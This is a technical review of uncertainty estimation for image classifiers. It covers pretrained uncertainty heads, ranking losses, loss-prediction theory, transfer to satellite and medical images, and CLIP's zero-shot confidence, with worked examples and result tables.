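The original squared error trains a head to predict the size of losses, but ranking depends only on their order. Suppose two photographs have losses of 0.5 and 0.6. A head that predicts 0.56 and 0.54 has a mean squared error of only 0.0036 but gets the order wrong, while one that predicts 1.5 and 1.6 gets the order right with a mean squared error of 1. Li and colleagues used this kind of example to argue for training on ranks.

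Yoo and Kweon had a different problem with squared error. Their classifier was still learning, so its losses kept falling, and the module mostly learned to follow that trend instead of the differences between images. Freezing the classifier removes this problem. Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues dropped squared error because a downstream user might switch to a loss on another scale, and a head trained to match the old scale would then get large, harmful corrections during fine-tuning.

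They adopted Yoo and Kweon's ranking loss, which compares two images at a time:

ranking loss = max(0, −s · (u₁ − u₂) + m)

Here s is +1 if image 1 has the larger classifier loss and −1 otherwise. The margin m is the minimum required gap between the two uncertainties, which Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues set to 0.1. Suppose images 1 and 2 have classifier losses of 2.0 and 0.5, and the head outputs uncertainties of 0.30 and 0.25. Then s is +1, and the ranking loss is max(0, −0.05 + 0.1) = 0.05. The order is right but the gap is too small, so training pushes the two outputs apart until they differ by at least 0.1.

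The formula in *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties* differs from this and appears to be a misprint. It has no minus sign before s and puts the margin inside the brackets, which gives max(0, s · (u₁ − u₂ + m)). In the example this equals 0.15, and it falls to zero only if the head gives the harder image an uncertainty at least 0.1 lower than the easier one. A head trained with this formula would learn to rank images backwards. The experiments almost certainly used the correct version, because the paper's text describes the correct behaviour and its heads score well above 0.5 on most datasets.

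A head trained on ranks outputs numbers with no fixed meaning, so a user who needs probabilities has to calibrate them with labelled photographs.

### Results on twelve new datasets

The main experiments used ViT-Base, a medium-sized vision transformer that other researchers had trained on ImageNet-21k. Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues trained only the head and also measured the R-AUROC of the same model's class entropy.

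| Dataset | R-AUROC, uncertainty head | R-AUROC, class entropy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21k (upstream) | 0.791 | 0.798 |
| Caltech101 (everyday objects) | 0.758 | 0.808 |
| Oxford Pets (cat and dog breeds) | 0.740 | 0.724 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.739 | 0.716 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 0.706 | 0.696 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 0.691 | 0.697 |
| Oxford Flowers | 0.659 | 0.679 |
| Describable Textures | 0.649 | 0.610 |
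| CUB-200-2011 (birds) | 0.626 | 0.608 |
| Stanford Online Products | 0.607 | 0.591 |
| CARS196 | 0.589 | 0.554 |
| Treeversity (plants) | 0.560 | 0.565 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.495 | 0.524 |

The head's scores on the easiest new datasets are close to its score on ImageNet-21k, but on house numbers it is no better than chance. Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues explain this range by saying that the head does better on datasets that resemble ImageNet-21k and worse when the classes are very specialized. The two CIFAR collections suggest that the choice of classes matters even when the images are similar. Both contain tiny photographs of everyday things, but the head scores 0.739 on the one with 10 classes and 0.706 on the one with 100.

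The new datasets mostly contain new photographs of familiar concepts. ImageNet-21k includes many dog breeds, birds and household objects, so the upstream classifier had probably learned many of the classes in Oxford Pets and Caltech101. The good scores on those two datasets are therefore weaker evidence about performance on unfamiliar classes than they first appear.

On birds, the score of 0.626 is a modest but useful improvement. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, a specialist who checks 2,000 of the 10,000 photographs would find about 620 errors, compared with about 520 at the best average score from 2023 and 400 if the photographs were picked at random.

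The average over the three collections in the 2023 benchmark (birds, cars and products) was 0.608. Part of the improvement came with the new training procedure. On ImageNet-1k, the stop-gradient, the ranking loss and the other changes together raised Recall@1 by 0.065 and R-AUROC by 0.021. The new procedure clearly protected the embeddings, but the R-AUROC gain varied by up to 0.030 between runs, so the procedure may not have improved the uncertainty estimates.

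Moving to ImageNet-21k raised R-AUROC by another 0.028, with a variation of 0.014. This gain is more reliable, but its cause is unclear because the encoder changed too. The new encoder makes different errors, which may be easier to rank. A fairer test would keep the ImageNet-21k encoder and train one head on the full dataset and another on a small part of it.

The remaining gap to the benchmark's reference score of 0.68 is also hard to interpret. The score of 0.608 is about 60% of the way from chance to 0.68, compared with 38% for the best method in 2023. But the reference model was a ResNet-50 that Kirchhof and colleagues had trained on some photographs of the test classes and scored on the rest. The new head used a vision transformer and was scored on the usual test set, so the two scores concern different errors on different photographs. Training a classifier for the test classes on ViT-Base's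 embeddings would give a proper reference. Its score might be higher than 0.68, in which case the 60% figure is too high.

None of the 16 variations in training clearly improved the average. A smaller head scored 0.611 and a larger one 0.606. Blurring half of the training images gave 0.609, and blending pairs of images gave only 0.552. The best result, 0.614, came from a simpler optimizer, but Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues warn that one of so many attempts could easily look better by chance. The head's size and training details therefore probably don't limit its performance. The information in the embedding and the use of upstream classes to define the loss are more likely limits.

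### Why class entropy does about as well

Averaged over the twelve new datasets, the head scores 0.652 and class entropy 0.648. The head scores higher on seven datasets and entropy on the other five. Datasets that are hard for one also tend to be hard for the other, with a rank correlation of 0.99 between their scores.

One reason for the similarity is that entropy already predicts the classifier's loss. Suppose a classifier gives "sparrow" a probability of 0.7 and "finch" 0.3. If those probabilities are right, its loss will be −log 0.7 = 0.36 in 70% of such cases and −log 0.3 = 1.20 in the other 30%. The average is 0.61, which is the entropy. The head learns to rank the same losses from the same embedding, so a well-trained head and the entropy of a well-trained classifier should rank upstream images in largely the same order.

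Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues conclude that the head covers roughly the same concepts as ImageNet-21k's classes. On this account, the head has learned which kinds of photographs are hard to tell apart among 21,000 classes. This helps with birds because many of those classes are birds, but it helps little with house numbers.

The matching scores are only indirect evidence, though. Some datasets would be hard for any uncertainty estimate, for instance because their classes are narrow or many errors come from a bad neighbour rather than a bad image. The two estimates' scores would then rise and fall together across datasets even if the estimates had learned different things. Training two heads on the same frozen encoder, one with bird photographs and one without, would test the explanation directly. If coverage is what matters, the head trained without birds should do worse on birds and about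 the same on cars.

Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues call class entropy impractical because ViT-Base's classifier has 17 million weights, while the uncertainty head has only about 0.7 million. This is a weak objection for someone who has downloaded ViT-Base, since the classifier comes with the encoder, which has about 86 million weights itself. Their stronger objection is that entropy is unavailable for encoders trained without classes. But the published heads learned from a classification loss, so the heads' results don't show how well the method works for encoders trained this way.

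### When a loss predictor can beat the classifier

In *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) compare a loss predictor with the classifier's own estimate of its loss. They define the loss predictor's advantage as how much lower its mean squared error is. They prove that this advantage can be substantial only if the classifier is badly calibrated within some group of inputs that the loss predictor can recognize.

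Suppose a binary classifier gives "warbler" a probability of 0.8 for each of 200 photographs. A warbler appears in 160 of them, so the classifier is perfectly calibrated overall. But 0.8 is too low for the sharp photographs and too high for the blurred ones. Under the classifier's own probability, the expected squared loss on each photograph is 0.8 · 0.2 = 0.16.

| Photographs | Share showing a warbler | Loss the classifier expects | Actual average loss |
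|---|---|---|---|
| 100 sharp | 95% | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| 100 blurred | 65% | 0.16 | 0.25 |

A head that can detect blur could predict losses of 0.07 and 0.25, which are more accurate than the classifier's own estimate. But anyone who knows about the blur could also correct the classifier's probabilities to 0.95 and 0.65. The classifier's own loss estimates would then be right in both groups, and the head would lose its advantage.

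A classifier that is calibrated within every recognizable group is called multicalibrated. The theorem says that

½ · A ≤ M ≤ √A′

where M is the multicalibration error, A is the largest advantage that any loss predictor of a given kind can have, and A′ is the same for a slightly larger family of loss predictors. If M is close to zero, no loss predictor of that kind can do much better than the classifier's own estimate. If M is large, some loss predictor in the larger family can.

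Gollakota and colleagues also tested this on tables of bank and credit data. Loss predictors had a larger advantage over badly calibrated models such as naive Bayes, and almost none over well-calibrated models. Rabanser and Papernot extend the argument to ranking, and show that how near a classifier's ranking comes to perfect depends closely on how well its errors can be predicted.

A loss-predicting head therefore either adds little to the network's classifier or reveals a fixable fault in it. The ImageNet-21k result looks like the first case, since the head scored 0.791 and entropy scored 0.798. The theorem is proved for two classes and squared error, so it doesn't strictly apply to R-AUROC with 21,000 classes, but the reasoning is similar.

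The theorem is less informative about new datasets because it concerns loss predictors that learn from labelled examples of the data they will be used on, and the pretrained head has no labels from the bird collection. Neither the head nor the entropy is based on learning what makes those 200 species hard to tell apart, so we can't use the theorem to predict which will rank the errors better.

Gollakota and colleagues expect loss prediction to be more useful when the head has information that the classifier lacks. A hospital might give the head a patient's medical history alongside the output of a classifier trained only on X-rays. The ornithologist could use the date and place of each photograph, which might show that the predicted species is never there in winter. Loss prediction can also help models that have no class probabilities. The image-outlining model Segment Anything, for instance,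 includes a module that predicts how accurate each outline is.

### Rejecting uncertain photographs in an image search

Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues also tested the head in a search for similar images. For each photograph in Oxford Pets, they found the nearest neighbour and counted an error if it showed a different breed. They then removed the most uncertain 10% of the photographs, first only from the queries and then also from the database.

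| Photographs used | Error rate, Oxford Pets | Error rate, ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.228 | 0.382 |
| Without uncertain queries | 0.196 | 0.343 |
| Also without uncertain database images | 0.163 | 0.307 |

Of every 1,000 pet queries, 228 originally had a wrong match. After the search rejected 100 queries, about 176 errors remained among the other 900, so about 52 of the rejected queries had a wrong match. Random rejection would have removed about 23 errors and left the error rate at 0.228. A perfect filter would have removed 100 errors and lowered the rate to (0.228 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.142. The head achieved a little over a third of the possible improvement, but it also rejected about 48 queries that had a correct match.

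Cleaning the database lowered the error rate about as much again, probably because it removed ambiguous photographs that clear ones would otherwise have matched.

Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues describe the procedure as fully unsupervised, but they report removing the most uncertain 10% of images *per class*. Computing the uncertainties requires no labels, but choosing 10% from each breed requires knowing which breed each photograph shows. A single threshold for the whole collection would need no labels and might give a different error rate.

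This matters most for the queries. The ornithologist's reference collection is already labelled, so they could remove the most uncertain 10% of photographs from each species. This would also prevent the filter from deleting most photographs of a species that is always hard to photograph. But they don't know the species in a new photograph, so they would have to use a single threshold for all queries. The experiment also doesn't compare the head with a simpler filter, such as rejecting photographs whose nearest neighbour isn't very similar. A search system already computes that similarity, so a pretrained head is worth adding only if it finds errors that the similarity misses.

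## Tests on satellite and medical images

The pretrained uncertainty head was no better than chance on house numbers, probably because they look so unlike the photographs in ImageNet-21k. Satellite and medical images are also very unlike ordinary photographs, but researchers can use them to test smaller changes by training on one country or hospital and testing on another. Heads trained on ImageNet ranked satellite images worse than chance, while heads trained on European satellite or aerial images also worked on images from other continents. In the medical studies, confidence ranked errors better than chance at new hospitals, but cut-offs and calibration often failed.

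### Sixteen heads from four datasets

*On the Generalization of Representation Uncertainty in Earth Observation* uses the method of Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues, in which a small head learns to rank images by a frozen classifier's loss. It compares four upstream datasets on four sizes of vision transformer, from ViT-Tiny to ViT-Large.

| Upstream dataset | Images | Classes | Width of a pixel on the ground |
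|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21k | Ordinary photographs | About 21,000 | Not applicable |
| BigEarthNet | Satellite images of Europe | 19 types of land cover | 10 m |
| BigEarthNet-5 | The same satellite images | Forest, agriculture, sea, urban areas and wetlands | 10 m |
| Flair | Aerial photographs of France | 19 types of land cover | 20 cm |

The study then tested the heads, without further training, on four collections that were new to all of them. Woody and Waititu are aerial photographs of trees in Chile and New Zealand, with pixels 50 cm wide. MARIDA contains satellite images of marine debris near coasts and river mouths, and MLRSNet contains scenes from around the world with pixels from 10 cm to 10 m wide. The study also tested the heads on BigEarthNet and Flair, which were new only to heads trained on other data. The main tests used only the red, green and blue channels so the ImageNet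 models could process the images.

### Scoring images with several labels

The R-AUROC needs each nearest neighbour to be either right or wrong, but a satellite image usually has several labels. Suppose an image shows forest, a river and a road, and its nearest neighbour shows forest, a river and a field. The study replaces Recall@1 with Label Agreement@1, which has three versions for such images:

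- **One label.** The score is 1 if the two images share any label. These share two, so the score is 1.
- **All labels.** The score is 1 only if the neighbour has every label of the original image. The road is missing, so the score is 0.
- **Percentage.** The score is the share of the original image's labels that the neighbour has, which is 2/3.

None of these versions penalizes extra labels. A neighbour that showed all 19 types of land cover would get a perfect score on each.

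For segmentation datasets, where every pixel has its own label, the study also compares the proportions of each class in the two images and the main class in each cell of a 3 × 3 grid. A coastline with the sea on the left has the same class proportions as its mirror image, but their grids don't match.

Some of these scores can take many values between 0 and 1, but the AUROC can only be computed for two groups. The study therefore uses the Coefficient of Predictive Ability (CPA), which splits the scores into two groups at every cut-off and takes a weighted average of the resulting AUROCs. Suppose four images have three labels each, their neighbours share 3, 2, 1 and 0 of them, and the images' uncertainties are 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9.

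| What counts as an error | Pairs to compare | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| At least one label missing | 3 | 1 |
| At least two labels missing | 4 | 0.75 |
| All three labels missing | 3 | 1 |

The only mistake is that the image with two missing labels has a lower uncertainty than the image with one. Weighting each AUROC by its number of pairs gives a CPA of (3 · 1 + 4 · 0.75 + 3 · 1)/10 = 0.9. The CPA has the same scale as the AUROC and equals it when there are only two possible scores.

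The supplement to *On the Generalization of Representation Uncertainty in Earth Observation* gives exact results for an in-distribution test, in which heads were trained and tested on BigEarthNet.

| Measure | ViT-Tiny | ViT-Small | ViT-Base | ViT-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, one label | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| CPA, one label | 0.429 | 0.437 | 0.427 | 0.544 |
| Agreement, all labels | 0.526 | 0.592 | 0.664 | 0.716 |
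| CPA, all labels | 0.657 | 0.646 | 0.616 | 0.607 |
| Agreement, percentage | 0.796 | 0.827 | 0.857 | 0.880 |
| CPA, percentage | 0.607 | 0.596 | 0.569 | 0.575 |

Larger encoders found better neighbours, but their heads were mostly worse at ranking the errors that remained.

Three of the four one-label CPAs are below chance (0.5). The study attributes this to the very small number of failures, which does make the scores noisy. But noise should push some scores up and others down, and all eight one-label scores for models using radar or extra wavelengths are also below 0.5.

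The number of labels may be a better explanation. In the study, complex scenes tended to get higher uncertainty. A scene with many labels is more likely to share at least one with its neighbour, but less likely to share them all. An estimate that only counted the types of land cover could therefore score below 0.5 on the one-label version and above 0.5 on the all-labels version, as these heads mostly did. Computing the CPA separately for images with the same number of labels would show how much of the score comes from counting.

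### Good embeddings with bad uncertainty estimates

On satellite and aerial images, the ImageNet heads consistently scored below 0.5, and the heads trained on such images did better on nearly every measure. The one-label version was again the exception. Yet the ImageNet encoders found neighbours with about as much label agreement as the encoders trained on satellite images. An ImageNet model used to search satellite images would therefore return useful matches, but its uncertainty estimates would tend to be higher for the good matches than for the bad ones.

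The study attributes this failure entirely to the heads. An ImageNet head learns which everyday things are hard to tell apart, and this may well be useless for telling wetland from farmland. But each head was attached to its own encoder, so the comparison changed both. Two encoders can be equally good for finding neighbours but differ in how clearly hard images can be identified from their embeddings. Training a head with satellite images on the frozen ImageNet encoder would separate the two explanations. If that head worked, users could keep their encoder and replace only the small head.

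### New countries and the open sea

The heads trained on Flair, a set of French aerial photographs, had the highest scores on every measure in both Chile and New Zealand. They beat the heads trained on BigEarthNet even though BigEarthNet covers much more of the world. This is probably because Flair is more like the test images, which are also aerial photographs and have 50 cm pixels. Flair's pixels are 20 cm wide, while BigEarthNet's are 10 m wide.

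The heads trained on land cover did about as well on MARIDA's marine images as on datasets closer to their training data. This is weaker evidence of transfer to a new domain than it seems, at least for BigEarthNet. Marine debris was new to these heads, but the sea is one of BigEarthNet-5's five classes, and both BigEarthNet and MARIDA use Sentinel-2 images at the same resolution.

Merging BigEarthNet's 19 classes into five did not harm transfer. With the two smaller transformers, the five-class heads did better than the 19-class heads on most datasets and measures, and with the two larger ones, both kinds of head performed similarly. This comparison isolates the effect of the number of classes better than the earlier move from ImageNet-1k to ImageNet-21k, because the images stayed the same.

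### Image resolution

To test the effect of resolution, the study shrank the BigEarthNet training images from 120 pixels across to 60, 30 and 16 (20, 40 and 75 m of ground per pixel) and trained a separate ViT-Large on each version. The full-resolution head did best on Flair, Woody, Waititu and MLRSNet, which contain finer detail. On BigEarthNet and MARIDA, training images of 60 or 30 pixels were enough, but 16 pixels made the results worse on almost every dataset.

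Shrinking the images also lowered the classifiers' F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false labels, from 73.8% to 60.3%. The heads learned from those classifiers' losses, so they may have had worse training data. This experiment alone therefore doesn't show that the training and test resolutions should match.

A second experiment, which tested the same heads on Flair images shrunk by factors of 2 to 32, is more convincing. The heads trained on sharper images did better at first, but their advantage disappeared at a factor of 8, and beyond that the heads trained on coarser images did better. If the heads trained on coarser images were simply worse, they should have stayed behind at every factor.

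The study concludes that users should match the ground resolution, but its results only loosely support this. A Flair pixel covers only 6.4 m even after the image is shrunk by a factor of 32, so the head trained with 10 m pixels should have been the best match, yet heads trained on coarser images did better. The amount of detail in the image may matter more than ground resolution. A 512-pixel Flair image shrunk by a factor of 32 is only 16 pixels across, the same as the smallest training images.

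### The discard test

Label agreement evaluates an uncertainty estimate using the neighbours that the estimate's own encoder finds. The study's discard test instead checks whether the estimate predicts the errors of a separate model trained for the new task.

1. Train a model on labelled images from the downstream dataset and record its loss on each test image.
2. Sort the test images by the pretrained head's uncertainty, which uses no downstream labels.
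3. Remove the most uncertain images in 200 equal batches.
4. After each removal, compute the average loss on the images that remain.

If the uncertainty estimate is good, the average loss keeps falling. The study also reports the fraction of steps at which it falls. For example, average losses of 0.50, 0.45, 0.46 and 0.40 fall at two of the three steps, which gives 0.67. This fraction ignores the size of each fall, so a long series of tiny falls could still get a perfect score.

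The loss of the heads trained on satellite or aerial images generally fell on every dataset except Flair. This is evidence that the uncertainty estimates work outside their own embedding space, on the losses of separately trained models.

On Flair, removing the most uncertain images did not steadily lower the loss for any of these heads, and the ImageNet head did best. These results used the average loss over each image's pixels. With the largest pixel loss instead, the satellite and aerial heads had nearly ideal curves and the ImageNet head failed.

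Ranking images by average pixel loss can give a different order from ranking them by maximum pixel loss. Suppose one image has 99 pixels with a loss of 0.05 and one pixel with a loss of 5, while another has 100 pixels with a loss of 0.2. The first image has the lower average (0.10 compared with 0.20) but the higher maximum. A head that detects small, difficult areas would rank the first image as more uncertain and appear wrong if judged by the average.

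The training task may have taught the heads to do this. To train on Flair, the study replaced the pixel labels with a list of the classes in each image, so a pond in one corner counts as much as a field that fills the rest of the picture.

The explanation is plausible, but the study used the maximum only after the average had given a bad result. The maximum also depends on a single pixel, whose label could be wrong. Flair is also an important exception because its segmentation model was the least accurate, with an average overlap between predicted and true areas of 57%, compared with 73% to 98% on the other segmentation datasets. Someone measuring the total area of forest would care about the average loss, so these heads would have been little help to them on Flair.

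Averaging uncertainty over pixels also causes problems in medical scans. Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024) note in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* that the size of the object biases average pixel uncertainty. In their tests on five collections of 3D scans, the best way to detect bad segmentations was to measure how much the outlines from different ensemble members overlapped.

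### Ranking pixels in retinal photographs

Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, trained a model to mark blood vessels in retinal photographs from the DRIVE collection and tested it on two other collections. The Dice score measures the overlap between the predicted and true vessels, with 1 being perfect. The AUROC measures whether wrongly labelled pixels have higher uncertainty than correctly labelled ones.

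| Test collection | Dice | Pixel AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| DRIVE (same collection) | 0.791 | 0.850 |
| STARE | 0.727 | 0.846 |
| CHASE_DB1 (children) | 0.726 | 0.835 |

Maganti concludes that uncertainty transfers better than segmentation does. But these AUROCs aren't comparable with an R-AUROC or a CPA, which rank whole images. Most segmentation errors occur at the edges of vessels and at their thin tips, so an estimate that is high at edges and low elsewhere could score well on almost any retinal photograph. It could do so even if every photograph had the same average uncertainty, in which case it wouldn't help a doctor choose which photographs to check.

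The results are also too noisy to show that the uncertainty estimates remained so reliable. The paper reports AUROCs of 0.722 and 0.838 for what appears to be the same method on the same 20 test images. When Maganti repeated the training on different parts of DRIVE, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.83. The differences between collections, 0.004 and 0.015, are much smaller than this variation. Slight blur and noise lowered the AUROC from 0.765 to 0.648, so the estimate was not robust to every change in the images.

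### Chest X-rays from new hospitals

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) ranked decisions about whole images, which is closer to the ornithologist's problem. They trained two networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. A network flags each of up to 12 findings, such as fluid in the lungs, if its score for that finding passes a threshold. Its confidence is the score's distance from that threshold. The table shows how well confidence separated correct flags from false ones for one network, DenseNet-121.

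| Test hospital | Flags that were correct | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH (training hospital) | 35.8% | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 52.9% | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 43.4% | 0.685 |

Ranking by confidence was modestly useful at all three sites. In Hanoi, keeping only the more confident half of the flags lowered the share that were false from 56.6% to 42.1%. The thresholds transferred much worse. DenseNet-121 detected 42.4% of cases of fluid in the lungs at NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford, although it still ranked the Stanford patients for this finding with an AUROC of 0.83.

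The higher score in Hanoi could come from other differences between the hospitals rather than from X-rays that were easier for the uncertainty estimate. Software extracted the NIH labels from written reports, so some flags counted as errors there were probably correct, whereas five radiologists agreed on each label in Hanoi. All the Hanoi images show the chest from the same direction, while the other hospitals used a mixture of views. The mix of findings also differed, which affects the score when all findings are ranked together. Chapagai and colleagues therefore also looked at single findings at single hospitals. For DenseNet-121, confidence was clearly better than chance in 14 of the 20 groups with enough flags to test.

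A signal of model error can reverse direction between hospitals. Chapagai and colleagues measured how much of DenseNet-121's evidence for a flag came from inside the chest. As a predictor of errors, this measure had an AUROC of 0.484 at NIH and 0.618 in Hanoi. An error detector fitted to several signals at NIH gave this one a small negative weight, so including it made the detector worse in Hanoi.

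Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, tested whether calibration transfers between hospital systems. They trained two networks to recognize two conditions in X-rays from Stanford, then tested them on MIMIC-CXR, which contains X-rays from another hospital system. AUROC fell by 7 to 13 points. Temperature scaling fitted at Stanford changed the ECE on the new images by at most 0.006, and it increased the average confidence of wrong predictions in all four combinations of network and condition.

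That increase was inevitable because the fitted temperatures were all below 1, which raises the confidence of every prediction, right or wrong. The small change in ECE is more informative, because it shows that the correction learned from the Stanford images was of little use elsewhere. But Zhang and colleagues had only 202 of those images for fitting the temperatures, so a larger sample might have given a better correction.

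### Tissue slides with too few errors

The strongest image-level result comes from tissue slides. Tchokponhoue, Idri and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning*, combined five pretrained pathology encoders, each with its own classifier. They trained the classifiers to find breast cancer in lymph nodes on the CAMELYON16 dataset and tested them on CAMELYON17. In the best version, the entropy of the averaged prediction separated misclassified slides from correctly classified ones with a Cliff's delta of 0.66. Cliff's delta is the probability that a random misclassified slide has higher uncertainty than a random correctly classified one, minus the probability that it has lower uncertainty, so the AUROC is (1 + 0.66)/2 = 0.83.

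This score is much higher than those for birds or cars, but the task was also much closer to the training task. In both collections, the task is to decide whether a slide contains cancer, which the classifiers had learned from labelled slides. Most methods misclassified fewer than 3% of the CAMELYON16 test slides, which left too few errors to show how much the ranking changed between collections.

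### Difficult hospitals and difficult scans

Pooling several hospitals into one test carries the same risk as pooling ImageNet with bird photographs, because an uncertainty estimate can score well just by being higher for the difficult hospitals. *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection* (Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues, 2026) examines this with a model that outlines the prostate in MRI scans. The model's average Dice score was 0.93 at the training site, but between 0.18 and 0.89 at five others.

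The uncertainty estimate was the distance from the training scans, measured in several ways. The table gives each measure's AURC minus that of a perfect ranking, multiplied by 100, so lower is better.

| What the distance compares | All sites together | Average within each site |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the outlined prostate | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| DINOv3 embedding of the outlined area | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| DINOv3 embedding of the whole image | 6.6 | 7.3 |

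When all sites were pooled, shape was clearly better at identifying bad outlines than the embedding of the outlined area from DINOv3, a general-purpose pretrained encoder. Within sites, there was no clear difference between the two. The embedding of the whole image was poor at identifying bad outlines within a site, probably because it mostly captured what that site's scans look like.

These rankings are uncertain because each site has only 12 to 30 scans. Still, the choice of test should depend on the user. A reviewer who receives scans from many hospitals benefits from knowing which hospital's scans are difficult, but a doctor at one hospital needs to know which of that hospital's scans the model got wrong.

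### How far an estimate can transfer

The failure of ImageNet heads on satellite images suggests that the distance between domains matters, but the tests can't show how quickly uncertainty estimates get worse with distance, because they have no common scale for distance and most change several things at once.

| Test | What changed | What stayed similar |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to satellite images | Subject, viewpoint and classes | Method of training the head |
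| Flair to Chile and New Zealand | Country and classes | Aerial view and fine detail |
| BigEarthNet to MARIDA | Subject and classes | Satellites and resolution |
| NIH to Stanford and Hanoi | Patients, equipment, labelling and mix of findings | Definitions of the findings |
| DRIVE to other retinal photographs | Patients, cameras and annotators | The task of finding vessels |

The medical tests are weak evidence about the ornithologist's photographs because they keep the classes the same. The satellite tests are more relevant because the classes change too. To learn which change makes the uncertainty estimates less reliable, researchers would need to vary one factor at a time, as the satellite study did when it merged classes and shrank test images. They could also photograph the same places with two different sensors.

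Users can't tell from the uncertainty estimates alone whether a dataset is too different from the training data. *On the Generalization of Representation Uncertainty in Earth Observation* reports that a ViT-Large head trained on BigEarthNet gave higher uncertainties to BigEarthNet's own images than to the new datasets. The marine images in MARIDA got the lowest uncertainties of all, despite their unfamiliar subject. This may be reasonable if open water is easy to classify, but it means that a low average uncertainty doesn't show that a head suits a new dataset. Users would have to label some of the new images to find out.

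## Vision-language models, where class names define the new task

An ImageNet classifier has no classes for most of the ornithologist's species, but a vision-language model such as CLIP can classify images of them once the user types in their names. Its probabilities then refer to the new classes, so anyone with labelled test images can compute ECE or AUROC as usual, without further training. These probabilities are a strong baseline. Newer methods rank errors much better after training on labelled images from the target dataset, but they improve little on the baseline without such images.

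### From names to probabilities

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which learned from 400 million captioned images to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. To classify a photograph, the user puts each class name into a short text, such as "a photo of a chiffchaff". CLIP then computes the cosine similarity s_j between the photograph's embedding and the embedding of each text. A softmax turns the similarities into probabilities:

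p_j = exp(s_j / τ) / Σ exp(s_k / τ)

The sum covers every name on the list. The temperature τ is a constant that CLIP learned in training. It is about 0.01, so the formula multiplies each similarity by about 100 before taking the exponential.

The simplest uncertainty estimate is u(x) = 1 − max p_j. It is usually called maximum concept matching (MCM), a name introduced by Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022) in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*. It is the standard top-probability baseline, computed over a list of class names that the user can change.

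Suppose a photograph has these similarities to three names:

| Name | Similarity | Probability | Probability without "chiffchaff" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willow warbler | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Chiffchaff | 0.29 | 0.27 | Not listed |
| Goldfinch | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

With all three names, the uncertainty is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. If the ornithologist forgets to list the chiffchaff, the uncertainty falls to 0.02, although the photograph, its embedding and CLIP's answer do not change. If the bird is a chiffchaff, that answer is wrong, yet CLIP gives it a probability of 0.98.

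Ming and colleagues built MCM to detect images that belong to none of the listed classes, and they set τ to 1 for this purpose. All three probabilities in the example would then be close to a third. At such a high temperature, the top probability depends mainly on how far the highest similarity is above the list's average, whereas at CLIP's own temperature it depends mainly on how far the highest similarity is above the second highest. Papers on failure prediction use CLIP's own temperature, so "MCM" refers to a different score in those papers than in papers on detecting unlisted classes.

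### How the list changes the score

Adding a name can only raise the uncertainty, unless the new name becomes the top answer. Long lists also make errors harder to detect. *ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, 2025) had CLIP match web images to their captions and varied the number of captions it chose from. MCM detected wrong matches with an AUROC of 0.927 with 128 captions and 0.837 with 32,768. CLIP also makes different errors when it has more captions to choose from, so the decline isn't entirely due to the uncertainty estimate.

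The wording of the class names matters as well as the length of the list. *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Haghighat and colleagues, 2025) replaced ImageNet's 1,000 class names with 548 broader ones, then with 299 even broader ones. CLIP's accuracy was only 32.5% with the first list and 19.2% with the second, although a shorter list of broader classes should be easier. The AUROC of the top probability was 0.72 and 0.68, compared with about 0.81 for one CLIP model with the original names. People who caption photographs probably seldom use the broader terms, so CLIP has learned less about them. An ornithologist should therefore list every species that might appear, using the names people usually write.

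With suitable class names, MCM works on many new datasets. Lafon and colleagues tested it on 13 image datasets with a mid-sized CLIP model and found an average AUROC of 0.818. Results ranged from 0.641 on EuroSAT, a satellite image dataset, to 0.899 on CIFAR-10.

These scores are much higher than those of the uncertainty head pretrained on ImageNet-21k. For example, MCM scored 0.814 on cars and 0.866 on flowers, while the head scored 0.589 and 0.659. The two tests aren't directly comparable because they use different encoders and count different errors, wrong names for MCM and wrong neighbours for the head. But a difference this large fits the earlier evidence that class probabilities work better when they cover the classes in the test rather than ImageNet's. CLIP gets the right classes from the user's list and needs no labelled photographs.

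### Calibration without labels from the new dataset

For classification, a list of class names removes the obstacle to calibration that Kirchhof and colleagues described, because it defines both the classes and what counts as an error. The predicted probabilities can still be wrong.

A vision-language model's confidence is often fairly close to its accuracy. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that one CLIP model had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.043 across ImageNet and ten other datasets.

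| Dataset | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66.7% | 0.020 |
| Food-101 | 85.2% | 0.022 |
| Oxford Flowers | 67.4% | 0.028 |
| Stanford Cars | 65.6% | 0.045 |
| Caltech101 | 93.3% | 0.051 |
| Aircraft models | 23.9% | 0.054 |
| EuroSAT | 42.0% | 0.072 |
| Describable Textures | 44.3% | 0.082 |

CLIP misclassified most of the aircraft, but its confidence was about as low as its accuracy. That confidence could still be a poor guide to which predictions were wrong. In tests by Lafon and colleagues, which used a slightly different CLIP model, MCM's AUROC on aircraft was 0.757, below its average.

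Nobody tuned the model on these datasets, though some of their photographs may be among CLIP's 400 million training images.

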